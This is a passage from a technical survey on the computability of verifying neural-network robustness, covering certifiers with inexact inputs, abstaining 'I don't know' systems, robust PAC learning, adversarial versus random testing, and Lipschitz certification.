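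The contradiction in the proof may not arise. A program can always output x by storing and printing it, so the shortest program for x is at most slightly longer than x. The statement about x is therefore false for every n well above the length of the longest prompt. But the search program must be shorter than n bits, and it contains the checker, so the proof works only for checkers shorter than the longest prompt. At four characters per token, the average Vassilev uses, a million tokens are about four megabytes of text. A checker based on a language model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up two gigabytes. The proof also counts the theorem as satisfied when the statement is false for every forbidden prompt, because the checker cannot verify a false statement, but the theorem requires a true one.

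Rice's theorem would support the narrower claim that no guardrail algorithm can decide, for every program in a prompt, whether it would ever delete a file, if programs may run without limit. A guardrail can still stop the program after a fixed time or reject every program it cannot analyse. Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails is sensible whether or not his theorems hold.

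*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) objects to relying on finiteness. In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed restricting advanced AI systems to finite designs that always halt, because one could in principle check these exhaustively. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in all finite structures. A finite structure can record the complete run of a program that stops, so for every program there is a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops. Therefore, no algorithm can always decide whether a safety property holds for every possible finite system. The paper also states that exhaustive search decides the question for any one fixed finite structure, which is all a certifier needs if it receives one network at a time.

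## Deciding robustness when the numbers are known only approximately

Exhaustive search and the method of activation patterns both require every number in the problem to be exact, but some numbers can only be approximated. A sensor measures the input only approximately, a formula such as √2/2 may define a cut-off, and the weights of an analogue chip are physical quantities. In the inexact-input model, an algorithm can read such numbers to any finite precision. It can then determine whether a neural network is robust at an input unless two classes are exactly tied.

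### The smallest margin in the ball

Let r be the label that the classifier should keep at the input x, and let M be the smallest lead of class r anywhere in the ball of radius ε:

M = min over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of [F_r(z) − max over s ≠ r of F_s(z)].

As in the exact case, the classifier is robust if M is positive and not robust if M is negative. If M is 0, class r ties with another class somewhere in the ball but never falls behind. Strict robustness counts a tie as a failure, so it means M > 0. (The following argument does not come from a published paper, though each of its steps is standard.)

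The grid method for sigmoid networks also works with inexact numbers if the scores depend continuously on the input and the weights, and if the algorithm can bound how fast the scores change. ReLU and sigmoid networks meet both conditions. The algorithm only has to read the weights, x and ε precisely enough for the grid it uses.

The algorithm can bound its error on the network with two hidden neurons from the exact case. The margin is 1 − h₁ − 1.5·h₂, and M is 0.25 for the input (0.5, 0.5) and a radius of 0.25. If each coordinate changes by at most d, each hidden neuron changes by at most 2d and the margin by at most 5d. A grid with spacing 0.01 has 51 × 51 = 2,601 points in the box, and each coordinate of any point in the box is within 0.005 of that of the nearest grid point. The smallest margin on the grid therefore exceeds M by at most 0.025. Reading each weight and constant to within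 0.001 changes the margin by less than 0.01 anywhere in the box. The total error is below 0.04, so the algorithm can confirm that M is positive. Errors in x and ε shift the edges of the box slightly, and the 5d bound covers them too.

This method is unusable in practice for images, because the same grid for 784 pixels would have 51^784 points, more than 10^1,300. But the method proves that M is computable, and this determines what an algorithm can find out about robustness.

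Suppose the algorithm produces numbers q_1, q_2, … with |q_n − M| ≤ 2^(−n). It declares the classifier robust as soon as q_n exceeds 2^(−n), and not robust as soon as q_n is below −2^(−n). If M is not 0, it reaches an answer by the time 2^(−n) is less than half of |M|. For M = 0.1, n = 5 is enough. If M is 0, the algorithm runs forever. An algorithm can therefore confirm every "yes" in finite time, which makes strict robustness a Σ₁ problem.

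### A cut-off at exactly 0.75

Strict robustness is not decidable in this model, and a classifier with one adjustable number is enough to prove it. Let the classifier take a single number z and assign label 1 if z is greater than a cut-off t between 0 and 1, and label 0 otherwise. At the input 1 with ε = 0.25, the ball runs from 0.75 to 1.25. With z and t as the two scores, M = 0.75 − t, so the classifier is robust exactly when t < 0.75.

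For t = 0.74, a reading of t accurate to within 0.004 confirms robustness, while t = 0.7499 requires accuracy to within about 0.00004. For t = 0.75, no finite precision is enough to decide, because the replies may also fit a slightly smaller cut-off, for which the classifier is robust. As in the test for x = 0, this argument covers general algorithms, so the SCI of strict robustness is 1.

The tie-breaking rule affects the problem's class but not its difficulty. If the input z = t got label 1 instead, the classifier would be robust exactly when M ≥ 0. An algorithm could then confirm every failure but not every case of robustness, so the problem would be in Π₁.

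Ties are rare among networks with random weights. Adding a constant b to the score of class r raises M by b, so exactly one value of b produces a tie, and that value has probability 0 if b is drawn from a continuous distribution. But people also choose numbers that lead to ties, such as ε = 1/3 in the network with two hidden neurons. Exact arithmetic detects this tie, but an algorithm that receives ε as 0.333… never does. A search for the largest radius at which a network is robust also approaches a tie.

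### Tolerance in the score and in the radius

Allowing a small tolerance in the score removes the difficulty. For a fixed τ > 0, the algorithm only has to give one true answer, either "M > 0" or "M < τ". At least one of them is always true, and both are true when M lies between 0 and τ. The algorithm computes M to within τ/3, then answers "M > 0" if the result is above τ/2 and "M < τ" otherwise. In the first case M is at least τ/6, and in the second it is at most 5τ/6, so the answer is always correct.

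With τ = 0.01, the algorithm has to read the cut-off t only once, to within 0.003. It answers "M > 0" if the reading is below 0.745 and "M < 0.01" otherwise. A certifier that treats the second answer as an abstention always stops, never makes a false declaration, and certifies every classifier whose smallest margin is τ or more.

The choice of τ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged but makes M a hundred times larger, so a tolerance of 0.01 can't be interpreted without knowing how large the scores are. A tolerance in the radius would be easier to interpret. The algorithm could answer either "robust at radius 0.25" or "not robust at radius 0.26". For the threshold classifier, the same reading of t is enough to do this. If the reading is 0.745 or more, t is at least 0.742, and the input 0.74 gets label 0.

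It does not work for every network. Two ReLU neurons can compute

|z − 0.9| = max(0, z − 0.9) + max(0, 0.9 − z).

Suppose this is the margin of label 1. The margin is 0.1 at the input 1, touches 0 at 0.9, and is positive again below 0.9. M is therefore 0 for every radius of 0.1 or more. An algorithm that runs until it confirms either M > 0 at radius 0.25 or M < 0 at radius 0.26 will never stop.

Counting the tie as a failure at the larger radius does not help either. Let the margin be |z − 0.9| + δ, where the algorithm can read δ only to finite precision. The only true answer is "not robust at radius 0.26" if δ is 0 and "robust at radius 0.25" if δ is positive, however small, so no algorithm can always choose correctly. The robustness radius jumps from 0.1 for δ = 0 to infinity for positive δ. Slack in the radius is enough only if M falls below 0 as soon as the radius grows past the point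 of a tie, while the tolerance in the score works without this condition.

### A third answer

Crook, Morgan and colleagues (2021) reach a more general result, which doesn't require scores, in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*. They use computable analysis, the theory of computing with real numbers through approximations. Their classifiers read an input to finite precision and either output a label or run forever, which they write as ⊥. The threshold classifier's value is ⊥ at z = t, because no reading can confirm which side of t such an input lies on.

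Crook and colleagues define a function, locallyConstant, that takes a classifier, an input x and a radius ε. Its value is 1 if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label, 0 if two inputs closer than ε to x get different labels, and ⊥ otherwise. They prove that this function is computable in ordinary n-dimensional space and some other spaces.

The proof uses two searches that run in parallel. The first looks for evidence of robustness. Whenever the classifier outputs a label, it has read only finitely many digits of the input, so it outputs the same label throughout a small box around that input. The search collects these boxes for each label and stops once finitely many boxes with the same label cover the ball. If every input in the ball has the same label, finitely many boxes are enough because the ball is compact. The second search runs the classifier on more and more inputs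 with rational coordinates, for longer and longer, until it finds two different labels. It eventually reaches any region with another label, because every such region contains a whole box and therefore rational points.

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so it covers support vector machines, random forests and sigmoid networks. The open question about exponentials doesn't affect the proof, because a tie that no known method can recognise leads to ⊥. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle either, because the classifier built from an arbitrary program p jumps at 0 if p stops, and so no algorithm that reads its input approximately could compute it.

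Verification of ReLU networks with exact weights gives yes-or-no answers, without ⊥. Crook and colleagues object that this approach requires an exact logical definition of any data set the question refers to, which is awkward for experimental data. For measured inputs, they suggest using the measurement error as the radius. If a gravitational-wave detector is precise only to within ε and another label occurs within ε of the reading, the reading does not justify the classifier's answer. To certify the true input at radius ε when the reading is within η of it, it is enough to certify the reading at radius ε + η, because every point within ε of the true input is within ε + η of the reading.

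Crook and colleagues also study the robustness radius of an input x. The search for evidence of robustness approximates this radius from below, and the search for a second label approximates, from above, the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. If the radius equals that distance, an algorithm can compute it to any accuracy. They state that the two are equal if x has a label, some other input has a different label, and every shell around x, however thin, contains an input with a label.

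This condition is too weak. Suppose the margin of label 1 is |z − 0.9| for inputs up to 2, then falls steadily, reaching 0 at 3 and becoming negative beyond it. The only inputs without a label are 0.9 and 3, so the condition holds at x = 1. But the approximations from below never exceed 0.1, while every input with another label is more than 2 away from x. The corollary needs a condition that also excludes margins that fall to 0 and then rise again.

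"Third answer" is a somewhat loose name for ⊥, because nobody ever observes it. While the computation is still running, a user cannot tell a tie from a very small margin. In one example, an automated trader buys, sells, or holds its position, and ⊥ stands for holding. This works because the trader already holds its position while the computation runs. In another example, a self-driving car uses locallyConstant to decide whether to trust its image classifier. It would need a similar default, such as distrusting the classifier until the computation returns a definite answer. Crook and colleagues say their procedures are not meant for implementation.

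### Checking a computed answer

Numerical software often reports whether a computation succeeded. MATLAB's linprog does this with an exit flag, a number that indicates success or some kind of failure. Bastounis and colleagues ran linprog's three algorithms for seven values of δ on their small linear program, whose minimiser jumps from near (0, 1) to (1, 0) as δ becomes positive. The exit flag indicated success in all 21 runs, although the error was between 0.12 and 1.4 in nine of them.

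MATLAB's lasso routine issues warnings instead. On a problem with two unknowns and eight values of δ, its default settings gave errors of 0.68 or more in seven cases without a warning. With the tolerance set to machine precision, it issued warnings for four wrong answers but not for the two at the smallest values of δ.

Better software could catch these particular errors, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that for certain classes of linear programs, basis pursuit problems and lasso problems, no algorithm can always decide whether a given algorithm has produced K correct digits. A randomised algorithm cannot do so with probability above 1/2. They call this checking problem strictly harder than the original problem, because it remains impossible even with an oracle that supplies accurate solutions to the original.

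The linear program above suggests why a checker can fail even when it can compare a program's output with a correct answer. (This illustration is simpler than the actual proof.) Suppose a program always prints (1, 0). That is correct if δ is positive and wrong if δ is negative. If δ is 0, every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a minimiser, so the program is correct again. Suppose also that an oracle supplies a minimiser to within a small error. It may return (0, 1) both when δ is 0 and when δ is negative but tiny. The checker then receives the same replies in both cases, although the printed answer is correct in the first and wrong in the second. To distinguish them, it would need to determine whether other minimisers exist, and the oracle supplies only one.

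On this example, a checker that is allowed to run forever can confirm the printed answer if δ is positive and refute it if δ is negative. It runs forever only if δ = 0, just as a certifier does if M = 0.

### The "I don't know" function

Hansen's group has also analysed systems that may decline to answer. They call a system trustworthy if it outputs either an answer correct to within a stated error or "I don't know". Such a system can have a "giving up" parameter n, which is roughly how long it may spend on the problem. For each input, it either outputs "I don't know" for every n or gives a correct answer from some n onwards. Its "I don't know" function is 1 on the inputs it eventually answers and 0 on the others.

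They prove that a function is the "I don't know" function of some trustworthy system with a giving-up parameter if and only if it meets two conditions. The set of inputs where the function equals 1 must be Σ₁, and some algorithm must answer correctly on all of those inputs. If the system has no such parameter and must answer once and for all, the function must also be decidable.

The theorem concerns computational problems in general, but it applies easily to robustness. When M is not 0, an algorithm can confirm this and then determine its sign. A trustworthy certifier with a giving-up parameter can therefore settle every case except ties, where M = 0. A certifier without the parameter cannot abstain exactly on the ties, because it would then decide whether M = 0, which no algorithm can do.

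| Procedure | M > 0 | M < 0 | M = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search without a time limit | Stops with "robust" | Stops with "not robust" | Never stops |
| Search with giving-up parameter n | "I don't know" until n is large enough, then "robust" | "I don't know" until n is large enough, then "not robust" | "I don't know" for every n |
| Test with tolerance τ | "M > 0" if M ≥ τ, otherwise either answer | "M < τ" | "M < τ" |

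Crook and colleagues' procedure is the search without a time limit. Stopping it after n steps and printing "I don't know" turns it into a trustworthy system of the kind Hansen's group describes. The two groups do not contradict each other, because they use different definitions. Crook and colleagues call verification computable in the sense that an algorithm eventually confirms each of the two definite answers, while Hansen's group calls a problem undecidable if no algorithm always stops with the correct answer. Both are true of the threshold classifier.

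Crook and colleagues expect that functions with more informative answers than theirs will generally be non-computable, and they leave the counterexamples to future work. A cut-off at 0.75 is one such counterexample for robustness. Their work also concerns the labels of a given classifier, whereas the exit-flag theorem concerns how close a vector is to the set of minimisers, which can suddenly grow from a point to a segment.

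### Equivalent descriptions and the consistent reasoning paradox

Hansen's group extends the exit-flag results to numbers that an algorithm receives as text, such as a sentence or a program that generates the digits. The algorithm can then inspect the text as well as the digits. Each number has infinitely many descriptions. The group calls a system consistently reasoning if it always stops and, whenever it solves a problem correctly under one description, also solves it correctly under every equivalent one.

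The "consistent reasoning paradox" applies to linear programs, basis pursuit and the lasso with an allowed error of 0.1. There are sets of these problems that a single algorithm can solve if each problem comes in one fixed description. Given other descriptions, this algorithm may run forever, but it never outputs a plausible wrong answer. However, no algorithm that solves the problems in their fixed descriptions also reasons consistently across different descriptions of the same problem.

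The threshold classifier shows how this happens. If the fixed description of the cut-off 0.75 is the text "0.75", a certifier can recognise that text and print the stored answer "not robust". For any other text, it reads the digits until they determine the answer. For any program P, let the cut-off t be 0.75 − 2^(−n) if P stops at its nth step and 0.75 if it never stops. The text of P then describes t, and the classifier is robust exactly when P stops. A certifier that always stopped and was correct for all such descriptions would therefore solve the halting problem.

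Explanations can fail for the same reason. The group proves that an algorithm can correctly answer every problem in a set of described problems even though, for one of them, the answer cannot be proved from the standard axioms (ZFC). For the threshold classifier, let P search for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, P never stops, t is 0.75, and the classifier is not strictly robust. But ZFC cannot prove this, because by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency.

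The paradox is less damaging to AI than its name suggests. People cannot recognise every description of 0.75 either, and the paradox arises mostly from requiring the system to always give a definite answer. Hansen's group shows that a trustworthy system with a parameter n that controls when it gives up can handle all descriptions consistently. It outputs "I don't know" for every n only on the one problem in the set that has several minimisers.

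The test with tolerance τ is consistent in the weaker sense that it may answer "M > 0" for one description of t = 0.745 and "M < 0.01" for another, but both answers are true. An algorithm that always stops can't avoid some dependence on how t is described. If its answers depended only on t, they could never change as t varied from 0 to 1, because computable functions are continuous.

When the questions concern programs instead of inexact numbers, a system that never errs must abstain on more than ties. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system A that determines whether programs always stop. A is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and people trust it if they assume it is accurate. In the simplest version, A always stops. One can then write a program G, as in the proof for the halting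 problem, that runs forever if A answers that G always stops, and stops at once otherwise. An accurate A never answers that G always stops, because G would then run forever. G therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted system cannot match human reasoning, in the strict sense that it cannot solve every case for which people have a proof. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their proof assumes that A is accurate. A second system given the same assumption could answer the question about G, but it would fail on another program. A ReLU network has no loops and cannot call its certifier in this way, so in the inexact-input model a certifier without a time limit fails to answer only when M = 0.

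## Learning a robust classifier from data

A certifier examines a finished classifier, which in practice has to be learned from labelled examples. The theorem on approximate minimisers concerns only how well a network fits training inputs that the algorithm reads to finite precision. Learning theory studies how well a classifier does on new inputs, and it usually assumes that the algorithm can read every example exactly. Even under this assumption, robust learning can fail because there are too few examples, the computation takes too long, or no suitable algorithm exists.

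### PAC learning and its robust version

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in 1984. The learner knows a class H of candidate classifiers and receives examples (x, y), each an input with its label, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The error rate of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new example. H is PAC learnable if, for every tolerance t and failure probability p, there is a number m such that, for every distribution, m examples are enough for the learner to produce, with probability at least 1 − p, a classifier whose error rate is at most t above the lowest in H.

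For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers and each classifier in H gives label 1 up to some cut-off and label 0 beyond it. If the true labels follow such a rule, the learner can place the cut-off at the largest example with label 1. The error rate then exceeds t only if all m examples fall outside a range of inputs whose probability is at least t, and the chance of this is at most (1 − t)^m. With 300 examples, the error rate is at most 1% with probability above 95%.

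A class H of classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off labels a smaller number 0 and a larger number 1.

In the robust version, an adversary may replace x with any z from a set U(x) of permitted perturbations, such as all inputs within ε of x. The robust loss of h at (x, y) is 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The robust error rate is the probability that this loss is 1, and it replaces the ordinary error rate in the definition. Omar Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for any choice of U, if the learner may return a classifier outside H.

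In both definitions the learner can be any function from samples to classifiers, even one that no machine could compute. In 2020, Sushant Agarwal and colleagues required the learner to be an algorithm whose output is a program that stops on every input. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner combined this requirement with robustness in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024). Their inputs are whole numbers or pairs of whole numbers, so finite precision plays no role. In their main theorems, they also assume that an algorithm can decide whether any given z belongs to U(x), since impossibility would otherwise be nearly trivial to prove.

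### An undecidable question in the perturbation sets

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a class can be both computably learnable and robustly learnable even though no algorithm can learn it robustly. They rely on Alonzo Church's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of first-order logic has a proof. An algorithm can, however, check whether a given text is a proof of the formula.

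Their class H applies a cut-off to the even numbers and gives label 1 to every odd number. They number all formulas and all proofs, and let the odd number 2j + 1 stand for the jth proof. The ith formula gets three even numbers: A = 6i, B = 6i + 2 and C = 6i + 4. The adversary may

- replace A with any odd number,
- replace C with B,
- replace C with 2j + 1 if the jth proof proves the ith formula.

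An algorithm can decide whether a particular replacement is permitted, because this requires checking at most one proof. But no algorithm can always decide whether the adversary can replace C with at least one odd number.

Suppose now the examples are A with label 1 (probability 1/2), B with label 1 (probability 1/6) and C with label 0 (probability 1/3). No classifier is robust at both B and C, because the adversary can turn C into B. If the formula has a proof, no classifier is robust at both A and C either, because the adversary can turn both into the same odd number.

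| | No proof exists | A proof exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts | B with C | B with C, A with C |
| Example that the best classifier gives up | B | C |
| Lowest robust error rate | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Label of B in the best classifier | 0 | 1 |

A classifier with the wrong label at B has a robust error rate at least 1/6 above the lowest, so a learner with tolerance 1/7 must usually get this label right. If an algorithm did so with probability 2/3 from M examples, one could run it on all 3^M possible samples, weight each result by the probability of its sample, and take the majority label for B. (The published proof uses an unweighted majority, but the three examples are not equally likely.) This procedure would decide whether the formula has a proof, which no algorithm can do. If the learner may be any function, computable or not, then one exists that gives the right label at B for every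 formula.

This theorem covers learners that return classifiers from outside H, but no classifier has zero robust error on its data. A second theorem covers data on which some classifier in H has zero robust error, but it applies only to learners that must return a member of H. Here every classifier in H gives all odd numbers the same label, and the examples are 2i with label 1 and 2k with label 0. The adversary can replace 2i with 2j + 1 if the ith program stops within j steps, and can replace 2k with 2j + 1 if the kth program does. The right label for the odd numbers therefore depends on which program stops, if either does. A learner that may return a classifier from outside H can easily handle these examples by returning one that, given 2j + 1, runs the ith program for j steps and outputs 1 if the program has stopped and 0 otherwise.

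### When the robust loss is not computable

Gourdeau and colleagues show that an algorithm that computes the robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for robust learning. Such an algorithm seems necessary because the obvious way to learn robustly is to look for the classifier with the lowest robust loss on the sample.

To show that it is not necessary, they arrange the inputs in rows, one for each formula. The first entry of a row stands for the formula and the others for all possible proofs. The adversary can move from the formula to any of its proofs, and from any entry back to the formula. Some classifiers in H split a row by giving the formula label 1 and the other entries label 0. Computing the robust loss of such a classifier at the formula would decide whether the formula has a proof. But a classifier that gives the whole row label 1 never has a higher loss than one that splits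 it, and its loss is easy to compute because the adversary cannot leave the row. The learner can therefore ignore every classifier that splits a row.

The other half of the claim uses a row for each program. The relevant classifiers for the ith row label its entries 1 up to some number j and 0 after that. The adversary can move from the start of the row to entry k if the ith program is still running after k steps. An algorithm can check whether the classifier with cut-off j is robust at the start by running the program for j + 1 steps. But some cut-off is robust exactly when the program eventually stops, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether a robust cut-off exists. No algorithm that has to return a member of H can robustly learn this class for all distributions.

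The perturbation sets in these proofs encode logical proofs or running programs, whereas in practice they are usually balls. For a ReLU network with rational weights and a ball in the maximum norm, the method of activation patterns computes the robust loss. If some network of this kind has zero robust loss on the sample, an algorithm can find one by trying networks one after another. Gourdeau and colleagues show that such a search is a valid robust learner if H has finite VC dimension and so does the collection of sets, one for each classifier in H, of inputs x where the classifier changes its label within U(x). Both dimensions are finite for a fixed architecture, by a standard argument about polynomial inequalities. The theorems therefore do not rule out computable robust learning for ordinary networks and data, although the search would take far too long.

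### A dimension that only rules classes out

In ordinary computable learning, an algorithm can learn a class H exactly when its effective VC dimension, a modified version of the VC dimension, is finite. The effective VC dimension is the smallest k for which an algorithm, given any k + 1 inputs, can output labels that no classifier in H gives them. For cut-offs it is 1, since the algorithm can output 0 for the smaller number and 1 for the larger.

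Gourdeau and colleagues define a robust counterpart, the computable robust shattering dimension. It replaces each input with a pair, z⁰ and z¹, that the adversary can turn into the same input. Choosing a label for the pair means choosing either z⁰ with label 0 or z¹ with label 1. The dimension is the smallest k for which an algorithm, given k + 1 suitable pairs, can find a combination of choices on which no classifier in H is robustly correct. ("Suitable" excludes pairs whose perturbation sets overlap in a way that would make some combinations impossible for every classifier.)

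If an algorithm can list the members of each U(x), computable robust learning is possible only when this dimension is finite. A finite value is not sufficient, though. The dimension never exceeds the effective VC dimension, which is 1 for the class in the proof about formulas A, B and C, yet no algorithm can robustly learn that class. Whether the version of the dimension without computability requirements characterises robust learnability was an open question in 2024.

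### Too few examples

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) describes a different barrier. The inputs are strings of n bits, the adversary can flip some of them, and the learner may use a number of examples that is polynomial in n. The classifier must label every perturbed input correctly, even when the perturbation changes the correct label. Without assumptions about the distribution, only trivial classes can be learned in this sense, even if the adversary can flip just one bit. A trivial class contains at most two classifiers, and if there are two, they disagree on every input.

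The simplest case resembles the fire trucks with the blue line. The correct label is either the first bit or the second bit, but the two bits agree in all the data, so no number of examples can show which rule is correct. Flipping one bit makes the rules disagree, so any classifier's answer on the flipped input is wrong under one of them.

The barrier remains even when the inputs are uniformly distributed. Suppose every bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the label is 1 exactly when 40 particular bits are all 1. A million examples will almost certainly all have label 0, so they contain almost no information about which bits matter. But in more than half of all inputs, at most 20 of those 40 bits are 0, so an adversary who can flip 20 bits can change the correct label to 1. For rules of this type, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the adversary can flip a number of bits proportional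 to log n, but not if that number grows faster than log n.

The barrier for these rules disappears if the learner can request the label of any input. The learner can then find which bits matter by starting with a string of 1s and changing one bit at a time to 0, since only those bits change the label.

### Too much computing time

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* argues that lack of data is probably not the main problem in practice. Its definition of robustness requires the label to stay constant around each input. If a set of N candidate classifiers includes a robust one for every task in a family, then a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to find a robust classifier by minimising the robust loss over the set. This does not contradict the two-bit example, where no classifier is robust under this definition because flipping one bit can turn both 00 and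 11 into 01.

However, going through all N candidates may take exponential time. A simple linear classifier solves the task in the main theorem if robustness is not required. But to find a robust classifier, an algorithm limited to statistical queries, which return averages over the data instead of individual examples, needs exponentially many queries. Gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples. The nearest-neighbour rule does not fit it, and its failure on this task is only a conjecture.

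The 2019 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues contains a simpler argument that doesn't depend on statistical queries. It starts from any problem that is hard to learn efficiently, appends the correct label to each input as an extra bit, and repeats every other bit 2k + 1 times. An ordinary learner can read the extra bit. An adversary who flips up to k bits can change the extra bit but not the majority among the copies of any other bit. A robust classifier therefore exists, but finding it means solving the original hard problem. Unlimited computing time would remove this barrier, but not the one posed by undecidable perturbation sets.

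### Robust and fragile networks that fit the same data

Minimising the ordinary training loss may not produce a robust network, even with plenty of examples and time. In the theorem on fixed architectures, the chosen set contained no robust network. By contrast, in 2023 work on verifiable accuracy, Bastounis and colleagues construct data for which a robust network and a fragile one share the same architecture and both have zero loss on all training and validation data.

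With 100 input dimensions, for example, half of the data are corners of a cube, with all coordinates equal to 0.1 or −0.1, and have label 1. The other half lie on the sphere through these corners, have at least one coordinate beyond ±0.12, and have label 0. The fragile network gives label 1 exactly when all coordinates lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so all inputs with label 1 lie on its decision boundary. The robust network uses the limits ±0.11 instead. No perturbation of Euclidean length below 0.01 changes its label for any of the data, while arbitrarily small perturbations change the fragile network's label for about half of them.

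Each network needs 200 hidden neurons, two for each coordinate, and a final step that outputs 0 or 1. The two networks have the same weights, and their constants differ by 0.01. Multiplying all the weights and constants in the hidden layer by 0.001 changes no label but reduces the difference to 0.00001. Smaller factors bring the parameters of the two networks arbitrarily close together. This closeness is partly a matter of scale, since the constants still differ by 10%. More importantly, no cost function that only compares outputs with labels at the data points can favour the robust network. A penalty on large weights does not help either, because both networks can have equally small weights.

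Adversarial training could distinguish the two networks, because it also evaluates them near the data. Bastounis and colleagues warn that checking every nearby point can be overwhelming in high dimensions, but in this example one random perturbation will almost certainly expose the fragile network. A perturbed corner stays inside the cube only if all 100 coordinates move inwards, which has probability 2^(−100).

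A certificate for the training data may not extend to future data. If k of the 2^100 corners move out to ±0.11, they lie on the robust network's boundary, and a sample may contain none of them. But corners rare enough to be absent from a large sample are also unlikely to come up later. With a million examples, the chance that all of them miss these corners and the next input hits one is below 0.0000004 for every k. This risk matters mainly if an attacker can choose the inputs.

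### Random tests and adversarial attacks

Unlike that fragile network, real networks have weaknesses that random tests rarely expose. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this difference on four image datasets in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), they trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes.

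They first attacked each image with a gradient-based method. Around every image where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's Euclidean length. The last three columns show how many of these images changed label at least once.

| Test images | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
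| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.52% | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

(The first three rows are medians over the two-class problems.) A single random perturbation succeeds even less often. In the talk *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton (2024) gave the example of an aeroplane image that the network mislabelled in only 4 of 2,000 tries, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

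The decision boundary near an image is often roughly flat, like a linear classifier's, so only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length points straight towards it, where d is the number of pixel values. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that linear classifiers withstand random noise about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55.

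Sutton and colleagues prove a sharper statement. If a flat boundary lies at distance a from the image, a random point from a ball of radius R around the image falls on the other side with probability at most

½ · (1 − a²/R²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10 and R = 2a, this is about 10^(−192). For R = 10a it is about one in ten million, so 2,000 tries should expose about 0.02% of the images, but the measured figure was about 41%. The theorem explains why random tests perform badly, but real networks are evidently easier to expose than a flat boundary would be. Their boundaries may curve towards the image, or the attack may have missed a smaller perturbation, in which case the random perturbations were larger relative to the smallest one than the table suggests.

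The fragile network of Bastounis and colleagues fails random tests because its data lie exactly on the corners of its boundary. The networks that pass have a small but positive distance between the data and the boundary, which is enough to prevent random noise from revealing the weakness. Noise is similarly limited as a defence. In experiments by Sutton and colleagues on CIFAR-10, training with large random perturbations greatly reduced accuracy but barely reduced the success of attacks.

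If a classifier correctly labels 2,000 independent random points in a ball around an image, one can conclude with 95% confidence that it mislabels less than 0.15% of the ball. Robustness requires that it mislabel no point in the ball. More tests lower the percentage but never bring it to zero. Choosing the test points carefully doesn't solve this problem either if the tester sees only labels, because another classifier could give the same labels at all the tested points and a different one in a tiny region between them.

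A tester with access to the weights can compute the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the linear model of Sutton and colleagues, this is exactly the shortest way to the boundary, so one gradient calculation replaces an exponential number of random tries. A tester who sees the scores but not the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes 3,073 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image.

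A failed attack does not prove robustness, because the gradient of a ReLU network describes only the facet that contains the input. But a tester who has the weights can cover the whole ball with the method of activation patterns or the grid method.

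## What working certifiers guarantee about running programs

The method of activation patterns and the grid method are too slow for most image classifiers, so working certifiers don't compute the smallest margin exactly. Some compute a lower bound on it, report the classifier as robust if the bound is positive, and abstain otherwise. Others add random noise to the input, which creates a new classifier whose robustness is easier to bound.

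### Lipschitz bounds

If a margin of 1 cannot fall by more than 2.5 per unit of distance, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.4. Lipschitz certifiers apply this reasoning, usually with Euclidean distance. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, bound the rate of change L of the lead over a rival class as follows:

1. For every layer except the last, bound the operator norm of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.
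2. In the last matrix, subtract the rival's row from the winner's row and take the length of the difference.
3. Multiply all these numbers.

ReLU adds no factor because it never moves two numbers farther apart. The certifier marks the label as robust at radius ε if its lead over every other label exceeds L·ε.

In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, the margin is 1 − h₁ − 1.5·h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The first layer's weight matrix lengthens every vector by a factor of √2, and the output weights (−1, −1.5) have length 1.80, so L is about √2 × 1.80 = 2.55. At the input (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 1, which gives a certified radius of 1/2.55, or 0.39.

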